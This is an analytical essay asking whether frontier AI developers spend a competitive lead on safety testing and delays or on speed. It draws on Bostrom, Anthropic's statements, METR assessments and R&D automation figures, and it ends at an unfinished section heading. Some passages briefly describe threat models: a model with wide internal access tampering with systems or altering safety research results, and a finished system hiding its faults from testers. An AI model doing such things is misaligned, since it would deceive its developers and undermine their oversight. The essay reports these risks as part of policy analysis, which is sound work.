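# Whether AI developers with a lead actually use it for caution

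## What a lead is and how it can be spent

A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. The companies compete closely, and at most times one of them has a model that the others cannot yet match. Its lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match that model. While the lead lasts, the company can test the model for longer and build better safeguards against misuse, or it can sell the model sooner and start on the next one.

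Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI companies as having to either slow down and risk falling behind or press ahead and risk a loss of control. A company with a lead can partly avoid this dilemma, because it can slow down for a while and still be first. Whether companies with a lead do slow down is disputed, but evidence can help to settle the question, since developers have held leads of various sizes since 2022. Arguments for keeping training methods secret often rest on the claim that secrecy keeps a careful developer far enough ahead to have time for caution. If developers use their leads to get further ahead instead, secrecy still protects the lead but doesn't provide the extra safety that was supposed to justify it.

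### From training to release

A frontier model begins with pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, that data included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. Further training, called post-training, then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves, as far as the developer can manage, the way the developer wants. The developer's staff start to use the model, and both staff and outside groups test it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. The developer may then give access to chosen partners, which is called a restricted release, and finally releases the model to the general public.

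These steps overlap in practice. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview at several points during training, on saved copies of the model, and for some tests it used a version without any safeguards. Early signs suggested the model was very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. It therefore arranged a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before opening it to wide internal use, which it had not done with any earlier model. Staff got an early version on 24 February. Outside testers, including government organisations, examined the model's abilities in cyberattack, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that people might lose control of it. When the system card came out in April, Anthropic was offering the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

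A developer can wait at any of these steps, and the waits that companies have reported range from a day to half a year. The earliest possible wait is before pretraining. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came later, between training and internal use. A developer can also let its staff use a new model, but not to build its successor. Anthropic now does this for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Amodei's announcement. The most familiar wait is just before release. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision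 before releasing GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites this as an example of a company keeping a development to itself.

### Public and internal leads

The size of a lead depends on which models one counts, because months can pass between the end of training and general release. A public lead is measured on models that customers can use, and an internal lead on models that a developer has trained but not released. If two companies sell products of equal quality but one has a far stronger model running on its own computers, that company's public lead is zero and its internal lead may be half a year. Outsiders can compare the products on sale, but they mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them about its internal lead.

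An internal lead matters more because developers use their models before releasing them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to exist inside companies first, where companies can use them to automate the work of AI researchers, their scarcest and most valuable labour. The leading developer then has the best tools for extending its lead. The report also raises the possibility that companies will cut back external releases to gain an edge over competitors, so a small or absent public lead would be poor evidence that a company is not ahead.

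*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release, meaning that what a company does with its best models in private determines which products appear later, and when. Some models may never be released, a possibility that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for. A revised version of that paper adds that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before release.

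*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects defining internal deployment by exclusive access, because that definition may leave out many important types of internally deployed model. It instead counts a model as internally deployed when the model does privileged work at the company, such as AI research, engineering, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. It calls models that only the company can use "unreleased models". The distinction affects what an internal lead is worth. A strong model that nobody uses for privileged work still gives its developer an internal lead, in the sense that rivals have nothing as good, but it does not help the developer extend that lead.

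Researchers in the field seem to expect more of this. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D*, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant described a middle course, in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to train cheaper models for sale (a technique called distillation). The company would withhold the large model partly to stop rivals from distilling it too. Its real lead would then be larger than its public models suggested.

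According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November announcement that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In Greenblatt (2025), *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the plan that relies on one leading company gives it a similar two to nine months to work on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The plan that relies on the US government allows one to three years, and the one that relies on strong international cooperation allows ten.

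### Ways to spend the time

To spend a lead on caution is to give up part of it for safety measures that the developer would otherwise have skipped. The last condition is easy to forget. Every large developer does some testing, and a company that takes six weeks over tests it would have run in any case has spent nothing. The main ways of spending a lead on caution are these:

- testing the model for longer, or letting outsiders test it, before anyone else can use it;
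- building better safeguards first, such as filters that detect and block dangerous requests, or stronger protection against theft of the model;
- restricting the release to chosen partners;
- delaying the next training run, or slowing it down;
- moving staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), whose three authors were all at OpenAI at the time, already covered much of this. It also included a willingness to abandon a project if it fails to meet a high bar of safety.

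A company can spend a lead on speed by launching a model as soon as its routine tests are done, building a range of products on it while rivals have nothing comparable, or using it to help develop its successor sooner. The reasons for hurrying are commercial. Askell and colleagues note that the first company into a market can make it costly for customers to switch, and can get scarce hardware, data and talent before others do. They add that these advantages do not always exist. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in some industries they do better. Where being first is worth little, a company can wait without losing much, so it would hardly need a lead to be careful.

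People who write about AI risk often call the cautious option "burning" a lead. The phrase goes back at least to July 2017, the date of a list later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses it to mean that one developer slows down alone and spends more time on safety, with enough of a lead to avoid falling behind. He distinguishes this from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down or stops even though others will overtake it. A developer can burn its lead without anyone else's agreement. But as Carlsmith says, it has only as much time as the lead gives it, which may not be much if every rival is racing too.

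The timing of the extra months also matters. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, that the 2023 calls for a pause in AI development made little sense to him then because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. The models of that period were too weak to show the kinds of misbehaviour that safety researchers wanted to study. He now argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. One can doubt his view of 2023 and still accept that a month of testing is worth more when the model can do the things people are worried about.

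### An invented example: four months in hand

Suppose Developer A finishes training a model on 1 January, and its only serious rival, Developer B, will finish an equally good one on 1 May. Each company needs eight months to build its next model, with staff using its newest model to speed up the work. Each also needs one month of routine testing before a release. A has an internal lead of four months and considers three ways to use it.

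A could release its model at once, on 1 February, four months before B releases its own. The income pays for extra computing power that takes a month off the next project, so A finishes its next model on 1 August. B, on its ordinary schedule, finishes its next model on the following 1 January, which increases A's internal lead to five months.

A could delay the release. It spends four more months on tests and safeguards, and its model goes on sale on 1 June, the same day as B's. Meanwhile, A's staff have been using the model since January, and A's next model is ready on 1 September as planned.

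A could instead delay its next training run. It releases the model on 1 February after routine tests, then puts off work on the successor for three months while it improves its security and its methods for controlling the model's behaviour. The successor is ready on 1 December, one month before B's.

| What A does | Public lead with the present model | Internal lead when A finishes the next model |
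|---|---|---|
| Releases at once | 4 months | 5 months |
| Holds the release, uses the model internally | none | 4 months |
| Delays the next training run | 4 months | 1 month |

Holding the release may well lose A the most sales, since it gives up four months as the only seller of the best model available. But it doesn't change A's position in the race for the next model, at least if A can do without the income. Delaying the training run uses up three quarters of A's internal lead, though outsiders would hardly notice because customers get the present model on the usual date.

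The two delays also guard against different dangers. Holding back a release keeps a model away from criminals and careless customers while the developer improves its safeguards, but it does little about what might go wrong inside the company. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for four months. Anthropic's risk report, however, described heavy internal use of the model for coding and generating data while it was not on general sale. The report examines the danger that a model with wide access to a developer's systems might tamper with them, for example by altering the results of safety research. Withholding the model from customers does not address that danger, but delaying the next training run does, because the more capable model does not exist during the delay.

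Shorter waits would use up only part of A's lead. If A kept its new model away from work on the successor for 14 days, as Anthropic says it now does, the successor would be delayed by at most two weeks, and probably less, because the engineers could keep using older tools. A six-week delay to pretraining, the length Anthropic announced in November 2026, would use up more than a third of A's four months.

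## The case that a lead buys caution

Developer A's four-month lead let it delay a model or its successor without falling behind. People who think a lead makes the world safer start from cases like this. They also assume the leading developer cares enough about safety to use its lead for caution.

### Bostrom on openness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, made the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017 after a first version in 2016. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest AI research in those years, and the newly founded OpenAI had made openness part of its name. Bostrom asked whether this openness was good in the long run. He used the term mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable.

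If everybody has the same algorithms, Bostrom reasoned, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. In a close race, the leader cannot pause without giving up its place. He imagined that designing, building and testing a way to control an advanced AI takes six months after the rest of the system works. A team that stops to do this may lose the lead to a less careful developer, and perhaps lose its influence over what happens next. The more teams are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

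If researchers could develop the safeguards in advance and add them on the day the system was ready, nobody would need to pause and the six months wouldn't matter. Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether they can, but he says a close race is particularly dangerous if control turns out to depend on the details of the finished system.

Safety can also reduce performance. Suppose a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader with close rivals could lose its place by accepting that handicap, while a leader far ahead might have "enough slack" to accept it for a time. Better methods might later remove the handicap. If they didn't, Bostrom thought, the leader might use the time to bring about enough global coordination to prevent the launch of faster but less desirable systems.

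Bostrom called his analysis tentative, and he did not conclude that developers should keep everything secret. He thought they should share safety techniques, as long as this didn't reveal too much else. He also thought openness in the early years might do no harm, since the ideas would have spread anyway before the final stage. A wide lead, he noted, makes a small group more likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He added that developers get less objective feedback about a system's safety than about its abilities, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outsiders might correct them.

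He wrote in a footnote that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded "whether or not they really are so". He was writing about groups that might exclude outsiders to protect their own focus on safety, but the warning applies equally to a developer that wants to stay ahead because it trusts itself more than its rivals.

Bostrom gives good reasons to think that a leader in a close race can't pause for long without losing its lead. He doesn't claim that a developer with a large lead would pause, and that doesn't follow from his argument. He discusses the options open to a frontrunner but offers no evidence about how frontrunners have behaved. Anyone who uses his argument to defend a particular company's lead has to add a premise about what that company wants.

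Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a November post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, writes that companies can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring during training or by delaying whenever a risky situation comes up. He expects them to do so mainly out of conviction, so they need both a lead over their rivals and some market power to pay for it. On this view, a company months ahead might still take fewer precautions if it were short of income.

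### Why a late pause may be worth the most

Bostrom (2026) returned to the subject in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which uses a set of models to examine when it would be best to launch an AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people alive today. By that standard, waiting has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and a successful launch might prevent most later deaths. He compares humanity to a heart patient choosing when to have a risky operation.

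His simplest timing model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at some level and falls exponentially, at a rate *r*, as safety work goes on. Waiting is worthwhile until that chance has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Take a starting risk of 20%. If safety work removes only 5% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 32%, so the best choice is to launch at once: waiting costs more lives than it saves. If the work removes half the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about two and a half years. If it removes 90% a year, the best wait drops to about 15 months, because most of the work is soon done.

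In Bostrom's later models, the speed of safety work changes. Before the advanced system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for the ways it fails, raise its abilities slowly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". He assumes very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for roughly another year, several years at about the old pace, and very slow progress after that. His advice on these assumptions, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to pause after the system is ready but before its full deployment. The best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years.

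Bostrom assumes the windfall and defends it as plausible, but he has no measurements of it because the system doesn't exist. It would be smaller if researchers could find most of the easy fixes on weaker models, or if the finished system could hide its faults from the people testing it. Still, Amodei relies on much the same idea when he complains that a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

Bostrom compares three ways to get such a pause: a leader using up its lead, a government moratorium and an international ban. He finds the leader's own pause relatively attractive. It needs no regulator, and it is unlikely to become a permanent ban because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger were very clear by then, the competitor might agree to wait as well. But the pause can only be as long as the lead. In the example with a 20% risk and very fast safety work, a leader six months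 ahead couldn't pause for the full 15 months, though it could reduce the risk of its own system to about 6% before its rival caught up. Bostrom adds that at the time of writing it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months.

Even six months used well would make only the leader's own system safer. The rival's system may be as dangerous as the leader's was at the start, unless the leader shares what it has learned or uses its position to stop the rival's launch. So the argument depends on safety methods spreading even while the leader keeps its methods for improving capabilities secret.

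The "swift" half of Bostrom's advice is about reaching the advanced system sooner, which doesn't necessarily widen a lead. In many of his scenarios the best plan includes speeding up, partly to get to the windfall. But if one developer speeds up and its rivals speed up with it, everyone arrives earlier and the leader has no more time than before. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

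Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI risk, has defended a plan to build a lead and then use it for caution. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in what he calls Plan C. Under this plan, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that take the danger seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, these companies agree on a pause among themselves and put their full effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

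Neither Mowshowitz nor Buterin accepts the plan. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks it is no different from an openly nationalist race, since both rest on the belief that "we" are the good side and should therefore get there first. He prefers rules that would still work well if everyone followed them, and this one would not, because every group that trusted itself would race. The plan is also hard to carry out, because a company must know how close its rivals are to release at the last possible moment, and developers mostly cannot see one another's internal leads.

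### Anthropic's race to the top

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 commentary by Dubach, divides their thesis into two parts. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded companies build it, so such companies have to stay at the frontier. The second is that competition over safety will then lead their rivals to improve too. Anthropic calls this competition the race to the top.

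In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them. He explicitly rejects the reading that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented staff, which gives competitors a reason to match them, and detailed public analyses of risk improve outside oversight. In recruiting, for example, when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

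Bostrom's leader needs a lead for the time to do safety work, while Amodei's needs it for influence, so that others will do the work too. If the influence is strong enough, caution puts the leader at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals take on the same burdens. But Amodei doesn't name the practices that spread through his recruits, and it matters how burdensome they are. A rival may copy a published policy or a new kind of test to keep its applicants happy, but it would take much more pressure to make it postpone a training run.

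Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. The race to the top works better for the leading company, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that stays ahead to improve its rivals' habits also gives them a reason to speed up, which may leave everyone less time to prepare. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes. He also claims the company has often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, to stay true to its mission.

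In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case for being first. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of a critical post about the company. The post's author claims that Anthropic's leaders once gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. A company that did this could still run a race to the top. It would have less influence on its rivals, but it would also do less to speed them up.

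### A national lead over China

The argument is also made about countries, where a lead over China would give the United States time to be careful. Bostrom's 2017 paper allowed for this, since its example of a frontrunner with enough slack was a large coalition with a sizeable lead in technology or computing power. Greenblatt's plan that relies on the US government is similar.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends the American lead in AI mainly by pointing to military strength and the danger of AI-powered repression. He writes that a country three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He credits export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment with much of the US lead, and wants democracies to share AI with each other while denying it to adversaries. He also calls for compulsory safety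 tests and a government power to block dangerous models. Such rules could slow American developers, and a lead over China would make that delay easier to accept, but Amodei doesn't make this connection in the essay.

In his November essay, he says he wants companies to slow down but rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. By that reasoning, American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. By his estimate, that lead is usually shorter than the one to three years in Greenblatt's plan.

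A company can use its country's full lead for caution only if its domestic rivals slow down too. Suppose one American company is two months ahead of its American rivals, which are eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. The first company can delay for two months without losing its lead if it acts alone, and for ten if the others hold back as well. The longer delay requires an agreement among the companies or a government that can slow them all. Bostrom writes in his 2026 paper that if the two countries were level, there might be little room for either to pause alone. He suggests that they could still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres stood idle.

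### What the view predicts

If a developer uses its lead for caution, it should test for longer and delay more after pulling ahead, and do less of both as rivals close in. It should also spend the extra time on additional safety work, not on finishing the product. Comparing a developer with itself over time is a fairer test than comparing it with others, because a company with a cautious staff may be slow whether or not it leads.

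The timing of a delay is also evidence of whether a leader is using its lead for caution. If so, the leader should end the delay at about the time a rival catches up, or earlier if it finishes the work it delayed for. Bostrom argues that delays are most valuable after a developer has a capable system and before it scales the system up or deploys it widely. Such delays should reduce the developer's internal lead as well as its public one. If there is a race to the top, rivals should also copy a leader's safety practices, including expensive ones, and do so more readily when the leader is further ahead.

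The view would be hard to defend if developers kept to the same release schedule whatever their lead, or if leads grew while safety work did not. Long delays by companies with close rivals would also count against it, since caution would then depend on something other than a lead.

Some supporters of this case can reply that the time for caution hasn't come yet. Decker thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, and under Plan C, careful companies should race until the critical point. On this view, quick releases between 2022 and 2026 prove little, because the lead was always meant for later. Amodei can't use that defence for Anthropic, because he has claimed that it has already given up parts of its lead. Comparing its release dates with its rivals' can show whether it did.

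## The case that a lead is spent on speed

Sceptics doubt that a developer with a lead will use it for caution, now or later. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to contain AI systems that misbehave, worries that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead. He finds it quite plausible that a company clearly ahead of the others would say it takes the danger seriously but do little about it. Sceptics describe five ways a leader could end up hurrying, most of which don't require anyone to be careless.

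### A lead of unknown size

A company can give up part of a lead only if it knows it has one, and it mostly can't see its rivals' unreleased models. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR learned of, all trained between July and October. A rival that judged Anthropic only by its products could easily have underestimated it, and Anthropic has the same difficulty judging its rivals.

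A leader that overestimates its rivals gives up some time for testing, but it probably minds that less than losing first place, which may happen if it underestimates them. Suppose Developer A thinks its nearest rival is equally likely to be one, four or seven months behind. Its expected lead is four months, but to be certain of staying ahead, it must wait less than one month. Its rivals reason the same way about each other, so they hurry too.

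Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, warns companies in his essay *Principles for the AGI Race* not to "race your own shadow". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a person can.) His example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, which many scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once it was clear that Germany would not succeed, but the project went on. Saunders suspects the Americans could have found out sooner how far behind Germany was. He also points out that a close follower may have got close by copying the leader, and if so, it may be unable to overtake the leader.

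Better information would help with this problem. Saunders wants companies to check how close a race is before they use it as a reason to hurry. For a race with China, that means consulting people who track the construction of Chinese data centres. A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggests that companies look for ways to prove they are ahead without revealing how they got ahead. But a company that learned more about its rivals might find that they were closer than it had hoped. If Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, accurate information would often give the leader little reason to relax.

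### Private income and shared safety

A company keeps the income from releasing a model. If delaying the release prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, including competitors, but nobody pays the company for the delay. Even a company that cares about the public therefore has a financial reason to delay less than would be best for everyone.

The revenue at stake is large. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). At tenfold growth, revenue rises by about a fifth every month. If a delay set Anthropic's whole growth curve back two months, the company would earn about a third less on any given date. Delaying one product might cost much less, since customers can keep paying for older ones. But Todd adds that revenue also pays for computing power, so lost sales can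 slow the next model too.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that the development of any new technology "bends toward money". Karpf notes that when Amodei published his September call for slower development, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who buy shares because of that figure will want the growth to continue, and they may be less patient with a delay than the company's founders.

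Amodei answers that rivals copy responsible practices to compete for staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect on the whole but thinks it may partly rest on a misunderstanding. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a responsible practice because Anthropic hopes to hear it, leading the company that lost the candidate to overestimate how much the practice matters. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases circumstances forced it to act as it did.

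Some of Anthropic's own arguments support the sceptics. In September Amodei recommended coordinated pacing partly because companies could do it "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company argued in June that a pause by one developer alone would only change who leads. That may well be true of a long pause, but a company with a lead of a few months could pause briefly and still be first.

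### A lead that feeds itself

Developers use their best model to help build the next one, so a company that is ahead may also move faster. The faster it moves, the more lead it gives up by waiting. Suppose the leader works at twice its rival's speed. It would gain a month of lead by working for a month and lose a month by waiting, so waiting would leave it two months worse off than working. If the two companies worked at the same speed, the difference would be one month.

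In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development its models do. Its R&D Automation Index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The company placed its work on the scale by reviewing internal records, including Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most. Claude "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction, and it "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

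By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. About 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were running on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged there is no standard method for measurements like its index, and that using AI to rate work done by AI carries risks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than any gain in speed, so Claude could lead a quarter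 of the tasks without bringing the next model much closer if people remained the bottleneck on the rest. People were already a bottleneck in programming by June, when The Next Web reported that Claude was writing code faster than Anthropic's staff could review it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of the current gain to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

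The estimate is uncertain, though. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the method used to analyse the test scores, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. Staff using the best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, something else must have been limiting progress, because the company's models were improving at only about twice the old rate.

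METR compared Anthropic with its own past. METR's results are good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but they don't show that the leader extends its lead, since competitors use their own models in the same way. The sceptics' argument depends on the leader gaining more than its rivals do.

A leader's strong models can also be a reason for optimism, because they can do safety research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both plan to use AI to help make later AI safe. If a company always gives safety research 5% of its resources, safety work will speed up along with everything else as AI makes researchers more productive. It could speed up more than capabilities research if a shortage of computing power holds back capabilities research more.

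Sceptics question whether companies will assign enough of their AI to safety work. These companies already employ many excellent human researchers and have most of them work on capabilities. Sceptics expect the companies to divide their AI researchers in much the same way, since the pressure to stay ahead will be at least as strong.

Anthropic estimates that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. The higher share for AI-driven research is mildly encouraging, but about 88% of that computing power went to other work. One week's figures can't show whether Anthropic gives more to safety when its lead grows.

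### Waiting for the model that matters

A company can sincerely intend to slow down and still never do it. It judges its present model safe enough to release and expects the next one to be dangerous. When that model arrives, none of the company's earlier releases has led to disaster, and a rival is a few months behind. The company can then judge this model safe enough too, and expect the danger to come from the one after. Sceptics expect this to continue even when a company builds the first AI with human-level abilities, because the second company will still be close.

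Both sides can cite Amodei's view that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but does now. He may have been right both times, and he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. A company that postpones caution once may still slow down later, but it has to recognise the right moment, which is difficult.

Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous automation of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further after reading her colleagues' assessment of Anthropic's speed. She thought progress had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic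 acceleration" in Anthropic's safety framework. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If specialists with access to internal data can't agree on whether a company has reached a warning threshold, its managers can sincerely believe that it hasn't.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) contrasts METR's finding with Amodei's appeal for a slower pace, which he published before METR had finished its work. The contrast is less damning than it looks because METR was measuring growth since October 2025, and nearly all of that came before the appeal. What Anthropic did afterwards is a better test. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR by promising a report on where the company stood against its own framework, along with new safety and security measures.

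Saunders proposes writing down in advance the conditions for leaving a race, one of which is a lead big enough that a company doesn't need to go faster. He thinks a company that left could stop trying to make its models more intelligent and have its staff work on products and reliability instead, which would also bring in some income. A company that had named such a lead in advance would find it harder to change its mind after reaching it.

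### Reasons to continue

The people who would decide on a delay have often spent years building the model. Saunders thinks that people who have worked hard on something, including on making it safe, can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. He describes a discussion at OpenAI about its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for measuring dangerous abilities. The highest level, Critical, included systems that might do AI research on their own and set off runaway self-improvement. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release such a system. When this came up, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether one couldn't imagine wanting to release it.

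Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release systems at the two highest levels unless it could reduce the risk. He gives the company some credit for this, but the chief executive still had the main say and could overrule the safety advisers. By the time Saunders wrote the essay, he and many or all of the others who had spoken up had left. If the people with the strongest doubts are the most likely to resign, a company can become more comfortable with risk even when nobody there has changed their mind. Anthropic loses people this way too. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

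Shlegeris imagines a company where only ten people are seriously worried about misalignment, and he sometimes imagines them having 3% of its computing power. He thinks they could still reduce the danger a good deal if their measures took few resources and made no trouble for anyone else. Commenters who know large companies from the inside found this far too hopeful. One put the group's share of computing power at perhaps 0.3% and doubted that any useful measure would avoid making somebody's work harder. Delaying a training run makes nearly everybody's work harder, so ten people would have little hope of delaying one.

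A company may also have an honourable reason to continue. Saunders says a company is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it believes its own victory would be better than a rival's. Anthropic's "race to the top" also gives it a reason to stay in front. Amodei admits a tension in this strategy, since a company that races to set a good example makes others race as well. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he thinks the example doesn't justify the extra racing, particularly as a company can also set one from second place.

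Some staff at AI companies do favor caution. Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Shlegeris makes an exception for Anthropic, where he thinks many people would try to implement reasonable safety techniques. The employees' statement is good evidence that some people at these companies care about more than winning. It is weaker evidence that a leader will slow down on its own, since the signatories asked for government help.

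### What this view predicts

If the sceptics are right, delays should be short compared with the lead. A two-week delay shows much more caution in a company one month ahead than in one a year ahead, so the length of a delay is weak evidence unless the size of the lead is also known.

If companies spend their leads on speed, longer delays should mostly follow events that leave them little choice, such as a serious incident, a government order or a shortage of computing power. These cases are hard to interpret because a careful company would also stop after an incident. Researchers can still check whether the company resumed as soon as it had fixed the immediate fault or used the interruption for work that the incident didn't require.

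If companies use a lead for speed, they would probably also prefer delays that don't set them back in the race for the next model. They might hold back a release while their own staff use the model, as Developer A did in its second plan. They would probably delay training less often, especially when outsiders would never have noticed the delay.

Both views expect companies to take less care as rivals close in, so a hurried release in a close race doesn't show which is right. They differ on what happens when a lead grows. Bostrom argues that a careful leader can then test for longer and delay training runs, while the sceptics expect the leader to keep to its old timetable and build the next model sooner. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a company that put off training a more capable model for much of its lead, without an incident or order forcing it to, and resumed when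 a rival caught up.

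## The case that caution depends on agreements and law, not on the lead

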